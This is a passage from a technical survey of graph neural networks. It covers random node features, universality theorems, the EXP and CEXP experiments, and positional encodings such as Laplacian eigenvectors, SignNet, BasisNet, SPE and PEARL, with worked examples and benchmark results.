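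The dominating-set experiment is weaker evidence for the theory. It measures how well the network reproduces the greedy algorithm's choices, not the size of the resulting sets, so it does not test the approximation ratio. Reaching even a score of 0.81 took ten layers, 1,024-dimensional vectors and 50,000 passes through the training data.

On three standard datasets of molecules and proteins, random features changed the scores of two architectures by between $-0.003$ and $+0.014$. Two of the six changes were statistically significant, both gains. Nodes in these datasets carry labels and have different degrees, so a network can already separate most of them. The evaluation followed Xu and colleagues' protocol, which Errica and colleagues criticised, so the scores themselves are probably too high. Gonon and colleagues cite later evidence that random features can reduce accuracy on new graphs,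 because a network may fit the particular values it saw in training.

### Every function on graphs of a fixed size

The theorem about local patterns does not cover properties of a whole graph, such as its diameter. Abboud and colleagues consider an arbitrary invariant function $f$ that assigns a number to each graph. Let $\mathcal X(G)$ be the output of a network with random features on the graph $G$. Their theorem states that for every size $n$, every invariant $f$ and all $\varepsilon,\delta>0$, there is a message-passing network such that

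$$\Pr\big(|\mathcal X(G)-f(G)|\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta\qquad\text{for every graph } G \text{ with at most } n \text{ nodes.}$$

The theorem gives one network for all graphs of up to $n$ nodes, but that network may depend on $n$, on $f$ and on both tolerances. A larger $n$ may require a different network, and *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (Nerem, Black and colleagues, 2026) shows that under common conditions the theorem does not extend to one network for all sizes. The theorem also assumes a global readout in every layer, because messages cannot travel between separate components.

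The proof turns random values into distinct labels, describes the labelled graph with a logical sentence, and then builds a network that evaluates the sentence. In an example with $n=7$ and $\delta=0.1$, each value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

1. The first layer compares a node's value with 980 equally spaced thresholds and records the results as a list of zeros and ones. Two nodes get the same list only if no threshold lies between their values. By the collision bound, this happens to some pair with probability at most $21/980$, or 2.1%. A continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1, so a value just above a threshold can produce an entry in between. The construction keeps the probability of this below 5%.
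2. When all lists are distinct, each node has a description that fits no other node. The graph is then said to be individualised.
3. A sentence can now describe the whole graph. For a triangle with a red, a green and a blue node, it reads: there are exactly three nodes, exactly one is red, one is green and one is blue, and an edge joins red to green, green to blue and blue to red.
4. If $f$ takes only the values 0 and 1, the proof joins the sentences of all individualised graphs with $f=1$ by "or". There are finitely many, because both the number of nodes and the number of possible labels are limited.
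5. A message-passing network evaluates the combined sentence. For a function with more than two values, the proof builds one such network for each value and adds up their outputs, weighted by the values.

The sentences belong to two-variable counting logic. This logic can express statements like "there are at least $k$ nodes $x$ such that...", but it has only two variable names, $x$ and $y$, which a sentence can reuse. Grohe gives the example "every node has at least $d$ neighbours", which needs two variables with counting but $d+1$ without it. Two variables are enough in step 3 because each part of the sentence concerns at most two nodes at a time. Without the colours, no sentence of this logic distinguishes two triangles from a 6-cycle.

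Step 5 relies on a theorem by Barceló and colleagues, which Grohe explains. A network evaluates a logical sentence from the inside out. One coordinate records whether each node satisfies the inner part of a formula. Summing this coordinate over a node's neighbours counts those that satisfy it, and a threshold compares the count with $k$. The readout does the same for counts over all nodes.

The resulting networks are enormous. For 1,000 nodes and $\delta=0.1$, the lists in step 1 have 20 million entries per node. The number of sentences in step 4 grows even faster, since there are 1,044 non-isomorphic unlabelled graphs with just seven nodes, and labels add more. Abboud and colleagues call the size prohibitive and expect it to be largely unavoidable for arbitrary functions, because the theorem also covers functions that are very hard to compute by any method. A function with a short description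 may need a much smaller network.

*Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Barrett and Pretorius, 2022) proves a version of the theorem with one output per node, for teams of agents, such as drones, that exchange messages before they act. An equivariant target function still has to give interchangeable agents the same output, so the paper also proves that a network with random features can distribute any given list of different actions among them, to within any chosen error and with probability as close to 1 as desired. On tasks that did not require this additional power, random features sometimes slowed training and led to worse behaviour.

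### The same average from different runs

Random features preserve invariance in expectation. Two runs on the same graph can give different outputs, but renumbering the nodes changes neither the probability of each output nor the average output. This is because the program draws the values independently from one distribution, so renumbering does not change how likely any assignment of values is. Gonon and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for equivariant node outputs.

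A single run can still distinguish one node on a ring from the others, such as the one with the largest random value. Averaging over many runs would remove this distinction, as it does in relational pooling.

When the graph determines the answer, any variation between runs is error. It can arise because nodes draw the same random value, or because training has not fully taught the network to ignore which values it received. Averaging the outputs over several draws reduces this variation. Suppose the correct output is 1, and each run gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A single output has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.08. But the average approaches 0.8 as the number of runs grows, so a systematic error of 0.2 remains.

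Gonon and colleagues prove that networks averaged over any fixed number of draws are still universal. They do this by making each run reliable enough that all the runs are likely to succeed together, so the proof does not show how much averaging helps. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote can help substantially. If each run on a given graph is right with probability 90%, the majority of 11 independent runs is wrong with probability 0.03%. But if each run on that graph is more likely to be wrong than right, adding runs makes a wrong majority more likely.

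### The EXP and CEXP experiments

Abboud and colleagues built a dataset called EXP to test whether training finds such networks. Each graph represents a logical formula, and the task is to predict whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The formulas come in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, and colour refinement cannot tell the two graphs in a pair apart.

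The smallest pair uses four variables $a,b,c,d$. Both formulas require that $a$ differs from $d$ and that $b$ differs from $c$. The first also requires that $a$ implies $b$, $b$ implies $c$, $c$ implies $d$ and $d$ implies $a$. This ring of implications forces all four variables to be equal, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The second formula instead has two shorter rings, which make $a$ equal to $b$ and $c$ equal to $d$. Setting $a$ and $b$ to true and $c$ and $d$ to false satisfies it.

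In the graph of a formula, each variable has a node and its negation has another, with an edge between them. Each condition of the form "this or that" has a node with edges to the two variables or negations it mentions. In both graphs, every variable node is adjacent to one other variable node and two condition nodes, and every condition node is adjacent to two variable nodes. Colour refinement therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs, for the same reason that it cannot distinguish two triangles from a 6-cycle. Each pair also contains an unrelated satisfiable part, identical in both graphs, which makes the task harder to learn.

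Abboud and colleagues generated 600 pairs of graphs and trained several networks on them. The plain network was an eight-layer graph convolutional network whose input showed only whether a node stood for a variable or a condition. The strongest competing network attaches vectors to sets of three nodes and has the power of 2-WL.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 50% |
| Random features, normal distribution | 98.0% |
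| Random features, uniform distribution | 97.3% |
| Three-node sets | 99.7% |
| Connected three-node sets only | 50.0% |
| Provably powerful graph network | 50.0% |

The plain network cannot exceed 50%, because it gives both graphs in each pair the same answer. Restricting the larger network to connected sets of three nodes discards exactly the sets that distinguish the two graphs in each pair. The provably powerful graph network is in theory as expressive as 2-WL, but it learned nothing useful here, so proven expressiveness is little guide to what a network will learn in training.

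The networks with random features used less memory than the network on three-node sets but took longer to train. For a graph of 50 nodes, a network with random features stores 50 vectors of 64 numbers, or 3,200 numbers, while the network on three-node sets stores 19,600 vectors, or about 1.25 million numbers. The network on three-node sets needed about 10 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach its best accuracy, whereas the networks with random features needed more than 100. They had to learn both to detect structure using the random values and to give the same answer for every draw. They were also sensitive to the learning rate and other settings, and their training became less stable with only a quarter of the data.

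A network can reach high accuracy on EXP without learning to decide satisfiability in general. The rings contain four, six or eight variables, so the 600 pairs share only three different cores. Those cores alone determine the answer, so a network can succeed by learning to recognise them.

The second dataset, CEXP, has another 600 pairs. In 300 of them, Abboud and colleagues replaced the satisfiable graph with a copy of the unsatisfiable one, to which they added a few edges until the formula became satisfiable. Colour refinement can distinguish these modified pairs, so a plain network could in principle learn to tell them apart.

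On CEXP, accuracy depended on how much of the input was random. With all 64 input coordinates random, the network stayed below 60% on the modified pairs and reached 91% on the unmodified ones. With half of them random, it classified both kinds perfectly. Networks with 8 or 56 random coordinates also did far better than the fully random one.

The main reason is that the fully random input replaced the information about which nodes stood for variables and which for conditions. A partly random input kept this information in its fixed coordinates, and the network could use those for the modified pairs and the random coordinates for the others. Constant input features don't carry this information, so this experiment does not show that partial randomness would help as much with them. Abboud and colleagues suggest a second advantage that would still apply with constant features. Message passing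 can spread a small amount of randomness through the graph, and less randomness leaves less noise for the network to learn to ignore.

### One layer that can hold the whole graph

Abboud and colleagues choose the functions inside the network to suit the target. Gonon and colleagues instead prove universality for one fixed form of layer, built from four ordinary neural networks $\rho,\phi,\alpha$ and $\psi$. If $x_k$ is the input at node $k$, including its random value, and $a_{ik}$ describes the edge from $i$ to $k$, the output at node $k$ is

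$$\rho\Big(x_k,\ \sum_{i\in N(k)}\phi(x_k,a_{ik},x_i),\ \sum_{j\in V}\alpha\Big(x_j,\sum_{i\in N(j)}\psi(x_j,a_{ij},x_i)\Big)\Big).$$

The last sum is a readout over all nodes, after each has collected messages from its neighbours. A single layer of this form is enough. The proof divides the range of random values into $M$ intervals and labels each node with the interval that contains its value.

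1. For every edge, $\psi$ writes an entry into an $M\times M$ table, in the row of the sender's label and the column of the receiver's.
2. The sums combine these entries into one table that contains all edges of the graph.
3. $\rho$ deletes the rows and columns of unused labels, which leaves an adjacency matrix of the graph. It then computes the target function from this matrix and returns the value for node $k$.

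For the triangle and 4-cycle with $\delta=0.1$, the proof uses $M=980$, so the table has 960,400 cells. The seven edges fill 14 of them, two for each edge.

The theorem covers directed graphs with a fixed number of nodes and several features on each node and edge. The target can be any measurable function, which includes practically every function used in applications, and the features can take arbitrarily large values. In this general form, the probability of success is over both the random features and the draw of a graph from a given distribution.

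Gonon and colleagues also bound the size of the four networks. Suppose that all features lie between 0 and 1 and that the target function is $k$ times continuously differentiable, with $k\ge2$ and bounded derivatives. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is then at most $\varepsilon$ on all such graphs at once, if each of the four networks has up to

$$c_1\log_2\frac1\varepsilon\ \text{ layers}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_1\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{c_2/(k-1)}\Big(\log_2\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^2\ \text{ non-zero weights.}$$

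Halving the error adds at most $c_1$ layers but multiplies the bound on the number of weights by more than $2^{c_2/(k-1)}$. Smoother functions have a larger $k$ and therefore a smaller exponent. The constant $c_2$ depends on the number of nodes, the number of features and $\delta$, so the bound can become very large even for graphs of moderate size. There are only finitely many unlabelled graphs of a fixed size, and for these inputs the constants matter more than the rate at which $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

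### Repeating the same layer

A network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of rounds on every graph, but many graph algorithms need more rounds on larger graphs. A recurrent graph neural network applies one layer repeatedly with the same weights, so the number of rounds can grow with the size of the graph.

In *Repetition Makes Perfect*, Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025) prove that such networks can compute every graph algorithm that never separates nodes that colour refinement leaves in the same class. The layers need only sums, finite-precision weights and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. By comparison, the weights that Morris, Ritzert and colleagues constructed in 2018 to match colour refinement depended on the graph.

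Random features remove the remaining restriction because they are likely to give every node its own colour. According to Nerem and colleagues' summary of the result, a recurrent network with random features can simulate any polynomial-time graph algorithm on connected graphs in polynomial time. Loukas had obtained a similarly general result in 2019, but only by assuming layers that could already carry out any computation. The recurrent network needs only simple layers because it applies them repeatedly. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't provide a training method for finding them.

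## Positional and structural encodings, 2020 to 2025

Extra input features can also come from the edges, such as the number of triangles through each node. The graph alone determines such a feature, so it adds nothing arbitrary. Laplacian eigenvectors, a very common encoding, also come from the edges, but computing them requires arbitrary choices. Their values can differ between interchangeable nodes, as identifiers do.

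Keriven and Vaiter (2023) point out in *What functions can Graph Neural Networks compute on random graphs?* that a message-passing network is equivariant if its encoding is. They also show that on large random graphs whose nodes all have the same expected degree, a network with constant features can approximate only functions with the same value at every node, provided its weights stay fixed as the graph grows. Colour refinement usually still separates the nodes of such graphs, but it relies on differences in degree that become negligible relative to the average degree.

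### Return probabilities and pattern counts

A random walk starts at a node and moves at each step to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, $D$ the diagonal matrix of node degrees, and $R=D^{-1}A$. Then $(R^k)_{ij}$ is the probability that a $k$-step walk from $i$ ends at $j$. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) formally defines the random-walk encoding of a node $v$ as the return probabilities $(R^k)_{vv}$ for $k$ up to a chosen length.

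| Steps | Triangle node | 4-cycle node |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

A network can use the three-step values to identify which nodes lie in the triangle without passing any messages. The encoding also splits the single colour class of the Frucht graph. Nine of its 12 nodes lie in a triangle and have a three-step return probability of 2/27, while the other three have 0.

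Renumbering the nodes only reorders the diagonal of $R^k$, so the encoding is equivariant and, by the orbit argument, never separates interchangeable nodes. The off-diagonal entries can still distinguish one pair of these nodes from another. All nodes of a 6-cycle have the same return probabilities, but a one-step walk from node 1 reaches its neighbour, node 2, with probability 1/2 and the opposite node, node 4, with probability 0. Storing these entries for all pairs takes $n^2$ numbers for each $k$.

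Substructure counts record how many copies of a chosen pattern contain each node. An automorphism maps copies to copies, so these counts are equivariant too. Numbers of returning walks determine some of them. For 4-cycles in the whole graph, Eliasof, Frasca and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Positional Encoding via Random Feature Propagation*, cite the formula

$$c_4=\tfrac18\Big(\mathrm{tr}(A^4)+\mathrm{tr}(A^2)-2\sum_v \deg(v)^2\Big),$$

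where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. A 4-cycle gives $(32+8-32)/8=1$, and a triangle gives $(18+6-24)/8=0$.

Counting larger patterns may require examining very many sets of nodes, and someone has to choose the patterns in advance. The right choice depends on the data. *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (Kanatsoulis, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) compares published results on ZINC, a set of 12,000 small molecules for which a network predicts a quantity related to solubility. Cycle counts reduced the average error from 0.209 to 0.115. Counts of fully linked groups of users did not help on the two collections of Reddit threads, where accuracy was 91.1% and 56.2% with them and 91.8% and 56.9% without them.

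### Laplacian eigenvectors

The Laplacian of a graph is the matrix $L=D-A$. Multiplying it by a vector $x$ with one number per node gives, at each node, the sum of the differences from its neighbours:

$$(Lx)_v=\sum_{u\in N(v)}(x_v-x_u).$$

An eigenvector of $L$ is a non-zero vector $x$ that $L$ only rescales, so $Lx=\lambda x$ for some number $\lambda$, called its eigenvalue. The encoding uses eigenvectors of length 1, typically those with the smallest eigenvalues, because their values change slowly along edges. The features of node $v$ are the $v$-th entries of these vectors. Many programs instead use the normalised Laplacian $I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, which has the same eigenvectors on regular graphs.

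On the path of five nodes, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and its eigenvector is constant. The next eigenvalue is 0.38, with the eigenvector

$$(0.60,\ 0.37,\ 0,\ -0.37,\ -0.60).$$

These values give each node's position along the path, but they also separate nodes 1 and 5, which are interchangeable. Multiplying the vector by $-1$ gives an equally valid eigenvector, so which end has the positive value depends on the sign the software happens to return.

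A repeated eigenvalue allows more choices of eigenvectors. The triangle has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, and every nonzero vector whose entries sum to 0 is an eigenvector for 3. The software returns two perpendicular eigenvectors, which form a basis for this eigenspace. The table gives each node's two coordinates in two valid bases.

| Basis | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.71, 0.41) | (−0.71, 0.41) | (0, −0.82) |
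| Second | (0, 0.82) | (−0.71, −0.41) | (0.71, −0.41) |

The nodes form the corners of an equilateral triangle when drawn in a plane, and every rotation or reflection of the drawing is also valid. Picking the node with the largest first coordinate gives node 1 in the first basis and node 3 in the second.

No equivariant rule can choose the basis. Such a rule would have to give all three nodes the same coordinates, but then each eigenvector would be constant and have eigenvalue 0. Any basis therefore adds information that the graph does not contain, so it can break ties, and the network's output may depend on which basis the solver returns.

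Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, found that two standard Python libraries, NumPy and SciPy, tend to return different eigenvector signs or bases for the same matrix, although each library's own results are consistent. Solvers for large sparse matrices often start from a random vector, so their results can change from one call to the next.

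Repeated eigenvalues are common. Lim's group found them in 64% of the ZINC molecules and in over 99% of the graphs in two social-network datasets. Symmetry is one cause. If $v$ is an eigenvector and $P$ is the matrix of an automorphism, then $Pv$ is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. When the path is reversed, $Pv$ equals $v$ or $-v$. If $Pv$ equals neither, the eigenvalue has at least two independent eigenvectors.

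Eigenvectors still involve far fewer arbitrary choices than identifiers if the eigenvalues are distinct. Eight eigenvectors have $2^8=256$ combinations of signs, whereas the nodes of a 20-node graph can be numbered in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways.

Egressy and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features*, describe a trade-off between giving the same node labels whenever the graph is the same and giving different ones whenever it is different. Constant features achieve the first aim, while identifiers and random features achieve the second at the expense of the first. Programs such as NAUTY compute a canonical numbering, which produces the same numbered graph regardless of the order in which the nodes were stored. A deep enough GIN with these numbers can distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs, but computing the numbers is at least as hard as testing isomorphism.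 The numbering must also give number 1 to one node of a triangle, even though all three are interchangeable, and the storage order may determine which.

Egressy and Wattenhofer tested an encoding that places the nodes in space so that straight-line distances approximate the number of steps between them. In their tests on regular graphs, networks using this encoding were better at finding the nodes that lie in a given pattern than those using canonical numbers or random features. The layout program is randomised, so the coordinates vary, but the distances between nodes stay roughly the same.

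### Removing the choice of sign and basis

Early work with Laplacian eigenvectors flipped their signs at random during training so that the network would learn to ignore the signs. This does not guarantee that the network will ignore them on any particular graph, and it does not address repeated eigenvalues.

SignNet, one of two designs by Lim and colleagues, removes the dependence on signs entirely. It passes each eigenvector and its negative through the same network $\phi$, adds the results, and combines the sums with a second network $\rho$:

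$$f(v_1,\dots,v_k)=\rho\big(\phi(v_1)+\phi(-v_1),\ \dots,\ \phi(v_k)+\phi(-v_k)\big).$$

Flipping the sign of $v_1$ only swaps the two terms of the sum. This form can express every sign-invariant function $h$ of a single eigenvector, by setting $\phi=h/2$. If $\phi$ and $\rho$ are equivariant, the two ends of the path get the same output again.

SignNet's output on the triangle still depends on the basis. In the table's first basis, the coordinates of nodes 1 and 2 differ only in sign, so SignNet gives them the same output, but it can give node 3 a different one.

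The second design, BasisNet, collects the eigenvectors of each eigenvalue as the columns of a matrix $V$ and uses only the product $VV^\top$. Rotating the basis leaves this product unchanged. For the eigenvalue 3 of the triangle, both bases give

$$VV^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&-1/3&-1/3\\-1/3&2/3&-1/3\\-1/3&-1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

An equivariant network that takes this matrix as input correctly gives all three nodes the same output. In the graph that also contains the 4-cycle, the diagonal entry for eigenvalue 3 is $2/3$ at each triangle node and 0 at each 4-cycle node, so BasisNet can separate the two groups.

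Lim and colleagues prove that BasisNet can count cycles of length 3, 4 and 5, determine whether the graph is connected, and count the walks of each length from each node back to itself. The eigenvalues and diagonal entries used in this proof are no more powerful than 2-WL. A version of BasisNet can approximate every continuous function that respects both renumbering and changes of basis, but its intermediate arrays may need on the order of $n^n$ numbers, or 10 billion for a graph of ten nodes.

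The table shows the average errors on ZINC for two message-passing networks, each with about 500,000 weights or fewer.

| Encoding | GatedGCN | GINE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.252 | 0.170 |
| Eigenvectors with random sign flips | 0.198 | 0.178 |
| SignNet, 8 or 16 eigenvectors | 0.121 | 0.147 |
| SignNet, all eigenvectors | 0.100 | 0.102 |

Only part of the improvement comes from sign invariance. When Lim's group processed the eight eigenvectors separately with $\phi$ but left out their negatives, GatedGCN's error was 0.148, about two thirds of the way from its error with sign flipping to its error with SignNet. Fixing each sign by a rule gave an error of 0.298, which was worse than using no encoding. SignNet with eight eigenvectors increased the time per training iteration from 8.2 to 10.6 seconds, and computing the eigenvectors of all 12,000 molecules took 15 seconds.

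### Small changes to the graph

In *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) report an error on ZINC of 0.156 for BasisNet and 0.085 for SignNet, although most ZINC molecules have repeated eigenvalues, which might be expected to favour BasisNet. They attribute BasisNet's higher error to instability, meaning that a small change in the graph can completely change the encoding.

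The triangle shows the problem if the edge between nodes 1 and 2 has weight 1.001 and the others have weight 1. The eigenvalues are then 0, 3 and 3.002, and the first basis in the table is the only valid one, apart from signs. If instead the edge between nodes 2 and 3 has the extra weight, only the second basis is valid. This happens however small the extra weight is. BasisNet also switches from its network for pairs of eigenvectors to its network for single ones as soon as the two eigenvalues differ, so its output can jump.

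The alternative by Huang and colleagues, called SPE for "stable and expressive positional encodings", replaces this switch with smooth weights. It computes several matrices of the form

$$\sum_i \phi(\lambda)_i\,v_iv_i^\top,$$

where $\phi$ is a continuous function of the eigenvalues $\lambda$ that treats them all alike, and passes the matrices to an equivariant network. The eigenvalues 3 and 3.002 receive almost equal weights, so the sum is close to a multiple of the matrix $VV^\top$ above, whichever edge has the extra weight.

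To state the guarantee, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the Laplacians of two graphs after the best matching of their nodes. If the networks inside SPE change at a bounded rate, the encodings differ by at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\Delta}+\Big(C_2+\frac{C_3}{\gamma}\Big)\Delta.$$

The constants depend on these networks and on the number $d$ of eigenvectors used. The eigengap $\gamma$ is the difference between the first eigenvalue left out and the last one used. Keeping only two of the triangle's eigenvectors gives $\gamma=3-3=0$, and the bound guarantees nothing, because the choice of second eigenvector is arbitrary. Using all eigenvectors removes the $\gamma$ term, but computing them takes time proportional to $n^3$.

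Huang and colleagues prove that SPE can approximate every continuous function that does not depend on the basis, and that it can count cycles of length 3, 4 and 5. In their experiments, allowing the inner networks to change faster lowered the training error but widened the gap between training and test error, so making SPE more stable reduces its expressive power.

Another test used drug molecules whose core structures differed from those in training. The score is the probability of ranking an active molecule above an inactive one. SPE scored 69.6%, compared with 68.0% without an encoding, 66.4% with SignNet and 66.3% with BasisNet. When the test molecules differed in size instead, SPE scored 66.0%, the same as no encoding, compared with 64.0% for SignNet and 60.8% for BasisNet. The size result is less certain because three of the four published SPE scores for this setting match another method's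 to the last digit, which may be a copying error.

### Random vectors in place of a solver

A standard way to find eigenvectors of a graph matrix starts with random node features. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector, with one entry per node, by the matrix and rescales the result after each step. The vector gradually turns towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. To find several eigenvectors, the method starts with several vectors and keeps them perpendicular.

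In random feature propagation, Eliasof and colleagues give the network the features from every stage of this process. The features from the first stage are random, and those from the last stages approximate eigenvectors.

The early stages already contain structural information. Let $r$ assign $+1$ or $-1$ to each node at random. The first two stages are $Ar$ and $A^2r$, and the sum of their node-by-node products is $r^\top A^3r$. On the triangle, this sum is 24 with probability 1/4, when all three signs agree, and 0 otherwise, so its average is 6. On any graph, the average is six times the number of triangles. On a 4-cycle, which has no triangles, single draws range from $-32$ to 32 but average 0. A network that receives several independent draws can therefore estimate the number of triangles from the first two steps, before any eigenvector has emerged.

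Random feature propagation approaches the leading eigenvectors if their eigenvalues differ in absolute value, but their signs remain arbitrary. When eigenvalues repeat, the basis also depends on the random start. The method therefore makes the ambiguity random rather than removing it. As with plain random features, the average output is equivariant.

With GINE on ZINC, the error was 0.162 with random features, 0.156 with Laplacian eigenvectors and 0.141 with both. The random-walk encoding reached 0.128 and random feature propagation reached 0.115. A larger version of random feature propagation, which learns the matrix and processes several random starts, reached 0.111. SignNet with all eigenvectors had already reached 0.102 with the same base model, so eigenvectors can do better than 0.156 if the network handles their signs correctly.

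### Averaging the encoding

PEARL, by Kanatsoulis and colleagues, uses random values to compute the encoding but then averages them out:

1. Remove all node and edge features from the graph.
2. Prepare $M$ separate inputs, each with one number per node. In the random version, these are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. In the basis version, $M=n$ and each input marks a different node with 1 and all others with 0.
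3. Run the same message-passing network on each input.
4. Average the outputs in the random version, or add them up in the basis version. Attach the result to the original features and pass everything to a second network.

If the first network were linear, the random values would average to zero, but products of these values can have a nonzero average. After three steps, a triangle node can hold the sum of the values at the ends of its eight walks, which includes its own value twice. Multiplying this sum by the node's own value gives twice the square of that value, plus products of independent values. The square averages 1 and the other products average 0, so the result averages 2 at each triangle node. At a 4-cycle node it averages 0, because no three-step walk returns to its starting node.

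Kanatsoulis and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, both versions of PEARL can count the cycles of length 3 to 7 through each node. They also prove that PEARL can approximate every continuous function of the eigenvectors that does not depend on the basis, but only when the outputs are combined with a much more powerful function than a sum or an average.

The basis version marks one node at a time, like the identity-aware networks of Jiaxuan You and colleagues, and is exactly equivariant for the same reason. The random version is equivariant only in the limit of many draws. To bring an output value within $\varepsilon$ of its average with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to use

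$$M=\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

draws, provided that the network's weights are small enough. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is 2,000 draws, whatever the size of the graph. The proof covers one output value at a time, so it does not guarantee that all nodes are accurate at once. In the experiments, 10 to 200 draws were enough.

PEARL averages before the second network begins, whereas relational pooling averages final predictions over numberings. Both versions of PEARL can perfectly separate all ten classes of the skip-link graphs, which relational pooling often misclassified, even with random, untrained weights.

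PEARL is also closely related to SPE. Multiplying repeatedly by $A$ and adding up the results with weights $h_k$ produces

$$\sum_k h_kA^k=\sum_i\Big(\sum_k h_k\lambda_i^k\Big)v_iv_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are now the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $A$. This has the same form as the matrices in SPE, with a polynomial as the weight function, but it requires no eigenvector solver. PEARL's stability bound does not contain the eigengap, although it grows with $\sqrt n$.

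### Accuracy and cost on larger graphs

Kanatsoulis and colleagues compared the encodings on ZINC and on two collections of Reddit threads. The threads average 430 users in the two-class collection and 509 in the five-class one. ZINC scores are errors, so lower is better.

| Encoding | ZINC | Reddit, two classes | Reddit, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GIN) | 0.209 | 91.8% | 56.9% |
| Random features (GIN) | 0.279 | 91.8% | 57.0% |
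| SignNet, 8 eigenvectors | 0.103 | 94.5% | 59.3% |
| SignNet, all eigenvectors | 0.085 | out of memory | out of memory |
| SPE, all eigenvectors | 0.069 | out of memory | out of memory |
| PEARL, random version | 0.070 | 94.5% | 60.6% |
| PEARL, basis version | 0.064 | not tested | not tested |

Plain random features made the predictions for molecules worse, while averaging over 50 to 120 draws gave one of the lowest errors. The models with encodings use a stronger base network, which has an error of 0.177 on its own, so the encodings explain only part of the difference from GIN. PEARL and SPE each have about 650,000 weights. The basis version's lead of 0.005 over SPE is close to the variation between runs of SPE, so PEARL's main advantage on molecules is that it needs less computation. The Reddit accuracies are the best values reached during training, and Errica and colleagues had shown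 that reporting such values inflates accuracy.

The methods that ran out of memory store numbers for every pair of nodes. A thread of 500 users has 250,000 ordered pairs, so a layer with 128 numbers per pair holds 32 million numbers. The random version of PEARL needs memory for only 500 nodes at a time if it processes its random draws one after another.

The largest test used a database from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, represented as a graph with about 38 million nodes. The network had to predict which existing posts a user would comment on in the next two years, and which posts users would link to a given post. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when the correct posts rank nearer the top. Times are in minutes per pass through the training data.

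| Encoding | Comments: score | Comments: time | Links: score | Links: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.47 | not reported | 10.73 | not reported |
| SignNet, 8 smallest eigenvalues | 13.77 | 82 | 10.86 | 26 |
| SignNet, 8 largest eigenvalues | 13.76 | 7 | 10.39 | 8 |
| PEARL, random version | 13.87 | 17 | 10.86 | 1 |
| PEARL, basis version | 13.80 | 13 | 10.94 | 5 |

On the comment task, all four encodings improved the score by about a tenth, with small differences between them, but their running times differed much more. Eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues are slow to compute on a graph of this size. The random version of PEARL matched or slightly exceeded the eigenvectors' scores, taking a fifth of the time on the comment task and a far smaller fraction on the link task.

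Encodings may not help on graphs whose nodes already have informative features. *OpenGT* (2025) tested them with DIFFormer, a graph transformer, which lets every node exchange information directly with every other node. Across eight node-classification datasets, Laplacian eigenvectors raised accuracy on two and return probabilities raised it on three. The largest gain was 4.5 percentage points on Cornell, a small dataset where accuracy without encodings varied by 4.4 points between runs. On Cora, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 75.2% with eigenvectors and to 74.1% with return probabilities.

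## Tasks in which interchangeable nodes need different answers, 2023 to 2025

BasisNet, SPE and the basis version of PEARL remove every arbitrary choice from the encoding, so they give interchangeable nodes equal features. This is a drawback in tasks such as leader election, which require different answers for those nodes. Using a more powerful equivariant network cannot help. Between 2023 and 2025, several papers proposed requirements to replace equivariance.

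### Two opposite nodes of a 4-cycle

Suppose a network must select two opposite nodes in a 4-cycle whose nodes have constant features and are numbered 1 to 4 in order. It can correctly select $\{1,3\}$ or $\{2,4\}$, with outputs $(1,0,1,0)$ or $(0,1,0,1)$ respectively. Rotating the cycle by one node swaps the two answers. All four nodes lie in one orbit, so a deterministic equivariant network gives them all the same score $p$.

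If the training data contains the answer $\{1,3\}$, the squared error is $2(1-p)^2+2p^2$, which is smallest at $p=1/2$. The answer $\{2,4\}$ gives the same error. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outputs, is also smallest at $1/2$. The network therefore learns the average of the two solutions, which is not itself a solution. Rounding the scores selects all four nodes or none, and tossing a separate fair coin for each node selects an opposite pair in only 2 of 16 outcomes.

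The coins fail because they are independent, whereas nodes 1 and 3 must agree and nodes 1 and 2 must differ. A probability distribution over whole answers can express this. Such a distribution is equivariant if renumbering the graph renumbers the answers and leaves their probabilities alone:

$$p(Py\mid PAP^\top,PX)=p(y\mid A,X).$$

If $P$ rotates the 4-cycle by one node, then $PAP^\top=A$ and $PX=X$, so the two solutions have equal probability. If wrong answers have probability 0, each solution has probability $1/2$, so a random draw gives one of them. The distribution has all the symmetries of the cycle, although neither solution does.

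Random features let a message-passing network make this draw. The first layer sums the random values of each node's neighbours. The second layer adds up the neighbours' sums, which on the 4-cycle gives twice the total of the node's own value and the opposite node's value. The network selects a node if half of the second sum exceeds the first. With the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for nodes 1 to 4, half the second sum is 1.3 for nodes 1 and 3 and 0.8 for nodes 2 and 4, so the network selects nodes 1 and 3. A single random number shared by all nodes would not work, because for each value of that number the network is an ordinary equivariant function.

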